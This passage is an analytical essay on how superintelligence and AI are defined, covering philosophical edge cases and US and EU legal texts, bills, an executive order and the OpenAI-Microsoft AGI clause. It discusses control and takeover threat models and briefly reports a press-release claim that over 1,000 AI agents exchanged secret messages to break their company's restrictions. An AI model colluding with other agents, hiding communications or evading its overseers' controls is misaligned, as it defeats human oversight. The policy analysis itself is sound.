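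In principle, people can improve a collective by adding members or by organising them better. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* doubts that adding members helps much, and claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Others reply that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries, and one who had worked on graphene says each new experiment was far harder than the last. The figures come from a forum comment, and another participant notes that several explanations fit the same facts. If the commenter is even roughly right, though, an organisation's size is a poor guide to its intelligence.

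### Millions of copies of one AI

Genewein and colleagues would count millions of AI instances acting at once as a single ASI. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom had already allowed a superintelligence to be "an ensemble of networked computers", so he can't have excluded companies from his definition just because they have many parts.

There are reasons to treat copies as more unified than employees. Copies share memories and pool what they learn, whereas an employee who learns to drive a forklift truck can only try to teach the others. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that copies could also have closely aligned goals.

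But Genewein and colleagues also imagine a different kind of collective, in which diverse specialists organise themselves through competition, as in a market. Its members might have different owners and work against one another. Such a collective seems more like an economy than a single intellect, and most people wouldn't call an economy intellectually superior to a person, even though an economy can make a pencil and no single person can.

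Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts, so they don't have to settle whether it is one mind or many. This requirement also excludes human organisations almost automatically, because no organisation of ordinary people can outperform the best large group of experts without better tools.

Organisations that combine people and AI are harder to classify. Suppose a company of twelve people and a million AI agents outperforms entire research fields. If the people only sign contracts, the agents are the ASI and the company is their legal owner. If the agents fail without the people's judgement, only the company as a whole meets the standard, and it isn't wholly artificial. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers both cases as long as the company counts as an intellect, but anyone defining ASI has to specify which system the definition applies to.

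### Systems that excel at one thing

Definitions of superintelligence deliberately exclude narrow systems. Genewein and colleagues explicitly rule out AlphaFold and the Go program AlphaGo because each is superhuman in only one domain. Wilks (2019) quotes a version of Bostrom's definition that requires an intellect to outperform people across "many very general cognitive domains". He explains that the clause about domains is necessary because computers have long outperformed people at narrow tasks, from arithmetic to chess.

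Without such a clause, even some animals would qualify. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* quotes Bostrom's observation that bats interpret sonar signals better than people do. Bostrom thought narrow systems would have many uses, but that only machines general enough to "substitute for humans across the board" would raise further profound issues. He required breadth to pick out those machines.

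The same question about breadth comes up within a single domain. In 2020 the chess program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows that another very strong program, Stockfish, can still misjudge positions that people evaluate easily. In its example, White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything, so the game is an obvious draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning. Stockfish is superhuman at chess if chess counts as one domain, but only at playing games if evaluating odd positions counts as a separate domain.

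### Which exclusions matter for control

The table sets each case against the three criteria, using the level that definitions of superintelligence require for capability.

| System | Artificial? | Capable enough? | Able to improve itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of an ordinary person at normal speed | Yes by origin, though copied from a natural mind | No | About as much as the person could |
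| The same emulation, a thousand times faster | Yes by origin | For Bostrom, possibly; for Chalmers, not through speed alone | Possibly |
| DishBrain | Yes by origin, no by material | No | It learns, but can't redesign itself |
| Genetically enhanced person | On most readings, no | Possibly | Possibly, by finding further enhancements |
| Person with a brain implant | Only in part, though Chalmers counts the whole system | Possibly | Possibly, by finding further enhancements |
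| Company or state | Yes by origin, but its members are not | No, except for Hillis and those who agree with him | Yes, by hiring and reorganising |
| Millions of AI copies | Yes | Yes, if they outperform large groups of experts | Possibly |
| AlphaFold or AlphaGo | Yes | No, because each is too narrow | Training improves its skill, but it can't redesign itself |

Arguments about control that depend on speed or copying apply to an emulation whether or not it is called AI, because it has the advantages of a digital system. The origin of its mind matters more to an argument that an AI's goals might be unlike any human's, because a faithful emulation would start with a particular person's goals. The emulation could still be dangerous if that person were a tyrant, but that is a different problem from training a system whose goals nobody knows.

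A definition that excludes living tissue could leave out systems as dangerous as the machines it covers. If an argument shows that nobody could control a machine far more intelligent than people, it also applies to an equally capable system that a developer builds from grown neurons. The main difference between the two is that nobody can copy a living culture exactly.

Whether to leave out enhanced people depends on the argument. A proposal to fit every superintelligence with an off switch makes sense for ASI, but switching off an enhanced person means killing her. She also has rights, can't copy herself and presumably cares about some of the same things as other people. However, an argument that relies only on the premise that less intelligent beings can't control much more intelligent ones applies to her too. Someone making that argument should either talk about superintelligence in general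 or explain why being human makes an enhanced person easier to control.

Whether to call an ordinary company a superintelligence is mostly a dispute about usage, since the label doesn't change a court's power over the company or whether it obeys the law. The comparison can still be useful for thinking about control, because people have long experience of restraining organisations that are more capable than any individual. They can do so partly because a company needs employees, who can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist. A company staffed by AI copies would lack this restraint, so experience with ordinary companies is weaker evidence about how easy it would be to control.

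Whether copies are counted separately or together matters for the same reason. If safety testers examined each copy separately, they might find a million human-level systems and no superintelligence, even though together the copies could do what no group of people could. Counting the copies together, as Genewein and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

Narrow systems show most clearly that excluding something from a definition doesn't tell us whether it is dangerous. AlphaGo is harmless because it deals only with the game, but a program that was superhuman only at breaking into computers would be just as narrow and much harder to contain. Stockfish can beat nearly everyone who plays it without understanding every chess position. Similarly, a system could defeat the people trying to control it without outperforming them in virtually all domains.

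## Definitions in bills, statutes and contracts

US and EU law define AI so broadly that a trained spam filter qualifies. Their definitions set no minimum level of capability and don't require a system to improve itself. Recent US bills on superintelligence set one, but this minimum level of capability is lower than the one in Bostrom's definition and close to what researchers call AGI.

### Four definitions of AI

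The main US definition is in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, which became law in January 2021. It covers a "machine-based system" that can, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under the definition's second sentence, such systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn these perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

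The first sentence closely follows a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. The OECD revised that definition in November 2023, and Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act (2024) closely follows the revision.

| | US statute | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whose objectives? | Human-defined | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
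| Must it infer? | Only the second sentence mentions inference | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Is "content" a listed output? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it adapt after deployment? | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No, systems vary | No, but it may |

Adding "content" made clear that the definition covers programs that write text or draw pictures. The other changes affect which systems count as AI.

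### "Machine-based", "human-defined objectives" and "infers"

"Machine-based" expresses the artificiality criterion without the ambiguous word "artificial". The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the EU definition explain that a machine-based system runs on hardware and software. The term covers quantum computers, and even biological systems if they provide computational capacity, so a computer made from living neurons could be an AI system in the EU. A company whose employees do all the thinking isn't machine-based, and neither is a genetically enhanced person.

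The phrase "human-defined objectives" fits a program that finds the shortest delivery route, because a person chose that objective. It fits many trained systems less well. For example, a news site might train a program to choose headlines that get clicks, and the program might learn to favour alarming ones. The owners defined getting clicks as an objective, but the program also learned one that nobody defined, which is to alarm people. The OECD's newer phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives", covers both.

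The older phrase, "human-defined objectives", could cause trouble in a law about superintelligence, since one of the main worries is that a system will pursue objectives that no human gave it. Someone might argue that such a system isn't AI under the US definition. This argument probably fails because the statute covers systems that "can" make decisions for human-defined objectives, and a system keeps that ability even when it pursues something else.

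The word "infers" separates AI from simpler software. Without it, the definition would arguably cover a thermostat, which decides when to turn on the heating to meet an objective that a person set, and so influences a real environment. The Commission's guidelines apply the word both to a system working out an output from an input and to its developers' use of techniques such as machine learning to derive a model from data.

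A filter that blocks every email containing a word on a list doesn't infer in the EU's sense, because the introduction to the AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. The US statute is less clear. The filter fits the first sentence of the definition because it makes decisions for a human-defined objective, but it doesn't fit the second because it builds no model. It is AI under the statute only if the second sentence describes typical systems instead of adding a condition.

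### Software that the EU guidelines exclude

The Commission's guidelines list four kinds of software that fall outside the EU definition.

| Kind of software | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools that improve established methods of mathematical optimisation | A model that approximates cloud physics to speed up a weather forecast |
| Basic data processing | A database that sorts and filters records |
| Classical heuristics (rules of thumb) | A chess program that searches through moves and judges positions by a fixed formula |
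| Simple prediction | A program that forecasts a temperature by averaging past ones |

These exclusions don't all follow from the word "infers". The guidelines accept that some of the optimisation tools can infer, but exclude them because they don't go beyond basic data processing. The guidelines also count early medical expert systems as AI because these systems draw conclusions from rules, even though people wrote the rules by hand. It is hard to see why working out a diagnosis from hand-written rules is inference but working out a chess move from a hand-written formula isn't.

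The chess example also shows that the definition depends little on capability. It could exclude a program much like Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, but would include a trained program that plays badly.

The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. But the borderline cases may not matter much, because few duties under the Act apply to every AI system. Most depend on what people use the system for. A program that ranks job applicants must meet many more requirements than a spam filter, although both count as AI. The EU can therefore define AI broadly without heavily regulating spam filters. A law that banned everything it defined would need a much more careful definition.

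### S. 2938

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would create a federal programme to test advanced AI systems, and it defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that somebody could easily modify to have them:

1. It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
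2. It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

This definition uses all three criteria, since it also requires the system to be AI. But a system can meet the second condition by matching people, while Bostrom's definition requires it to greatly exceed them in virtually all domains, not just most. Another Senate bill from 2025 uses nearly the same standard to define AGI. According to BillTrack50, it defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks". The same system could therefore be an AGI under this bill and, if it also met the first bill's other two conditions, a superintelligence under that one.

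The words "potentially", "could" and "plausibly" make the third condition easy to meet in one way, because a system never has to modify itself or even show that it can. But if the phrase about risks to humanity is part of the condition, a system that improved itself safely would not be a superintelligence. In that case, superintelligence would be dangerous by definition, and the tests that the bill calls for could not show otherwise.

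These problems matter less because no penalty in S. 2938 depends on the definition of superintelligence. The programme would study whether AI systems might become superintelligent and propose ways to prevent or manage that, including nationalisation. Researchers can begin the study with a rough definition and improve it later.

The penalties depend on a number instead. Anyone who develops a system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to take part in the programme, and deploying such a system without taking part would also be illegal. The fine is at least $1 million a day. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each connection strength and each token, or piece of text. A model with a trillion connection strengths, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about

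$$6 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 10^{13} = 1.2 \times 10^{26}$$

operations, just over the threshold. If its developers used 15 trillion tokens, they would need $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations and would owe the government nothing.

A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but can't do the same for human-level performance across most domains. The threshold's weakness is that it measures the computing used to train a system rather than what the system can do. If better algorithms get three times as much out of the same computing each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, developers could match the first model's capability two years later with about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, far below the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it in a joint resolution.

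The EU's AI Act also uses a computing threshold, but treats it as evidence. A general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer can argue that it poses no systemic risk.

### The Sanders and Casar ban

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill's definition of superintelligence changed before they introduced it on September 23.

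The first version, in Sanders and Casar's summary *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", a higher standard than matching it.

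The press release for the introduced bill, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition.

| | Summary, September 3 | Press release, September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people, the system must | Match or exceed them | Exceed them |
| Across | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Or it must be able to | Disempower humanity | Destroy or disempower humanity |

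The first version would have banned AGI. Even a system that matched a typical adult at half of all cognitive tasks might have been illegal, since half is arguably a broad range. Changing "match" to "exceed" narrows the ban less than it seems to, because the definition doesn't specify a margin or which people the system must exceed. A system slightly better than a typical adult in 11 of 20 domains would be illegal if the standard is a typical adult, but far below the limit if the standard is the best human in each domain.

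That ambiguity is serious in a criminal law. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a vague provision is valid just because it clearly applies to some conduct. So the sponsors couldn't defend the definition just by showing that it clearly covers a machine far better than everyone at everything. Prosecutors and developers would also need to know where the offence begins. The bill could make this clearer by naming tests, a comparison group and a passing score, or by letting the new department it would create set them before anyone could be prosecuted.

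The second half of the definition, about destroying or disempowering humanity, doesn't require a system to be capable in many areas. A system that was superhuman only at designing pathogens could qualify, even though nobody would ordinarily call it a superintelligence. This is an advantage in a law meant to prevent catastrophe, but nobody can safely test directly whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. The answer also depends on things outside the system, such as how easily someone could order the genetic material for a virus.

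The bill therefore also bans systems with certain warning signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three of these "precursor characteristics": the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Casar also said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

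The definition in S. 2938 requires a system to be broadly capable and to have the potential to improve itself, whereas under the ban the ability to modify itself can be enough to make a system illegal. The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites part of its own program, might therefore be illegal even though it can do little except write code.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The September 3 press release supports this by describing more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. Deception is an especially broad test, because any program that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive people.

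The sponsors could answer that they want to ban dangerous abilities in any system, including current ones. That position is consistent, but it makes "precursor" misleading, since a system could be illegal without being close to superintelligence or ever leading to it. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. For that to be true, the bill would need a test of deception that distinguishes a program that can play a liar in a game from one that misleads the people responsible for it.

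### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (2026) quoted its demand in a March draft bill on data centres.

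The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and much more demanding than the ones in the bills. The word "significantly" means the AI must outperform humans by some margin, but the statement doesn't specify how large.

A person could therefore sign the statement and oppose the Sanders and Casar bill without contradiction. She might want to ban machines that outperform everyone at almost everything, but allow one that is slightly better than an average adult in most fields. The statement also sets conditions for ending its ban, whereas the bill's ban is permanent. The statement's vagueness is less of a problem too, because signers only need to know what they are supporting, while someone who misreads the bill could go to prison.

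However, if a ban sets a high threshold, developers could lawfully build a system just below it, and if that system could improve itself, it might cross the threshold before anyone tested it again. This gives legislators a reason to ban less capable systems too. It would be clearer to ban superintelligence and add an explicit safety margin than to define every system within that margin as a superintelligence.

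### The order that renames AI

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times printed the full text. For now, the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3), except where the law provides otherwise. In federal reports, it therefore covers simple systems such as a spam filter that learned from labelled emails.

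The order's stated reason is that current systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A week before signing it, Trump said at the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. On the day he signed, he said "it's not artificial. It's very powerful", according to MeriTalk.

All of this takes "artificial" to mean "imitation". If the word instead describes where the intelligence comes from, a powerful system is as artificial as a weak one. The complaint about the word is reasonable, since many people hear it as "fake", but replacing it with "super" doesn't correct that misunderstanding. "Super" describes how much intelligence a system has, and the definition still sets no minimum level.

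The administration may also have wanted a more popular name. Hindustan Times describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of people preferred stricter limits on the technology. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

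The main objection, which Croxton (2026) makes in *'Super Intelligence'*, is that the name was already a term of art. The order writes it as two words, but the two forms sound the same, and people were soon misunderstanding one another. Trump announced his new name for AI in a speech to the United Nations, where he also said that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Casar replied that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump "says he wants to encourage it". Casar meant machines more capable than people, while Trump was at least partly talking about AI as a whole. They probably do disagree about superintelligence in Casar's sense, but these two statements don't establish that.

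The order has little immediate legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and places no obligations on private parties. The law firm thinks the order could matter later because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition of Super Intelligence that reflects the capabilities the order describes, and to assess whether that definition should replace the existing definition of AI.

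The 60 days ended on November 28, 2026, and no proposal seems to be public. The adviser may still have delivered one, because the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

If Congress did replace the old definition, existing laws that use it could cover fewer products. The order describes systems that let people achieve "what was previously impossible" across science, medicine and nearly every other field. A definition based on that description would exclude spam filters and probably most other software that now counts as AI. Congress could avoid narrowing the existing laws by keeping the old definition for them.

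Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, will make the new term "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably need a formal process that weighs costs and benefits, and companies might challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment. The rule could also confuse investors, because the term could refer to either a machine that surpasses every scientist or a chatbot on a company's website.

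### AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, one of its main investors, let Microsoft use OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute the declaration.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI's Charter instead defines AGI by comparing systems with people across most economically valuable work.

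Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but the test would misclassify some obvious cases. A system that only designed one very lucrative family of drugs could be an AGI under the contract, while one that could do any professional's job might not be if competitors gave away something equally good, because OpenAI could then charge very little for it. The reported wording also concerns profits that systems are *capable* of generating, so someone would have to forecast sales, prices and costs, and the two sides could disagree about all of them.

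The financial test makes more sense as part of a deal than as a definition. On this reading, "AGI" in the contract mainly meant the point at which Microsoft had been paid enough. Investors who had received the agreed return would have less reason to complain about losing access to later technology.

In October 2025 the companies announced new terms, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. These terms reduced the conflict of interest by taking the final decision away from OpenAI, and made that decision matter less. But the announcement didn't include a test for the panel to apply. Experts who favoured Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities could reject a system that others would accept because it could do most paid work.

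### Three systems under the legal definitions

Three hypothetical systems serve as examples here: a spam filter, an office assistant and a research agent. The filter learned to recognise spam from emails that people had labelled. The assistant does as well as a typical adult at most cognitive tasks and can work alone for weeks, but its developers have frozen it, so it can't alter itself. The agent trains its own successor without human help, but it is poor at almost everything except AI research.

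| Definition | Spam filter | Office assistant | Research agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI under the US statute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI system under the EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Super Intelligence" under the US order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Superintelligence under S. 2938 | No | Only if someone could easily let it alter itself | No, because it is too narrow |
| Superintelligence in the September 3 summary of the ban | No | Yes | Only if it could disempower humanity |
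| Superintelligence in the September 23 press release | No | Probably not, because it only matches people | Only if it could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Banned for a precursor characteristic | No | Possibly, if it can deceive people | Probably |
| Superintelligence in the 2025 statement | No | No | No |
| AGI under the reported profit test | Almost certainly not | Possibly | Possibly |

The definitions of AI cover all three systems, so a law that applied the same duties to everything it defined as AI would regulate the filter as strictly as the agent.

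Whether the office assistant is a superintelligence under S. 2938 depends on how its developers froze it. If they only changed a setting, someone could easily change it back, and the assistant might already be one. If letting it alter itself would take a year of engineering, it isn't, even though it does the same work for its users in both cases. It makes sense for the bill to include systems that are easy to modify, because otherwise a developer could avoid the definition by turning off one feature during an inspection.

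The research agent might not meet the third condition in S. 2938 even if it were broadly capable, because training a successor isn't clearly the same as modifying "its own functions". The original agent could stay unchanged while each new generation became more capable, as in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Adding "or build a more capable successor" to the condition would cover this case.

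The agent's owner would still have duties under S. 2938 if the successor took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. The bill's definition of a developer includes any person who owns an advanced system, not only one who designs or codes it, so a company could not avoid the fine by arguing that none of its employees had built the successor.
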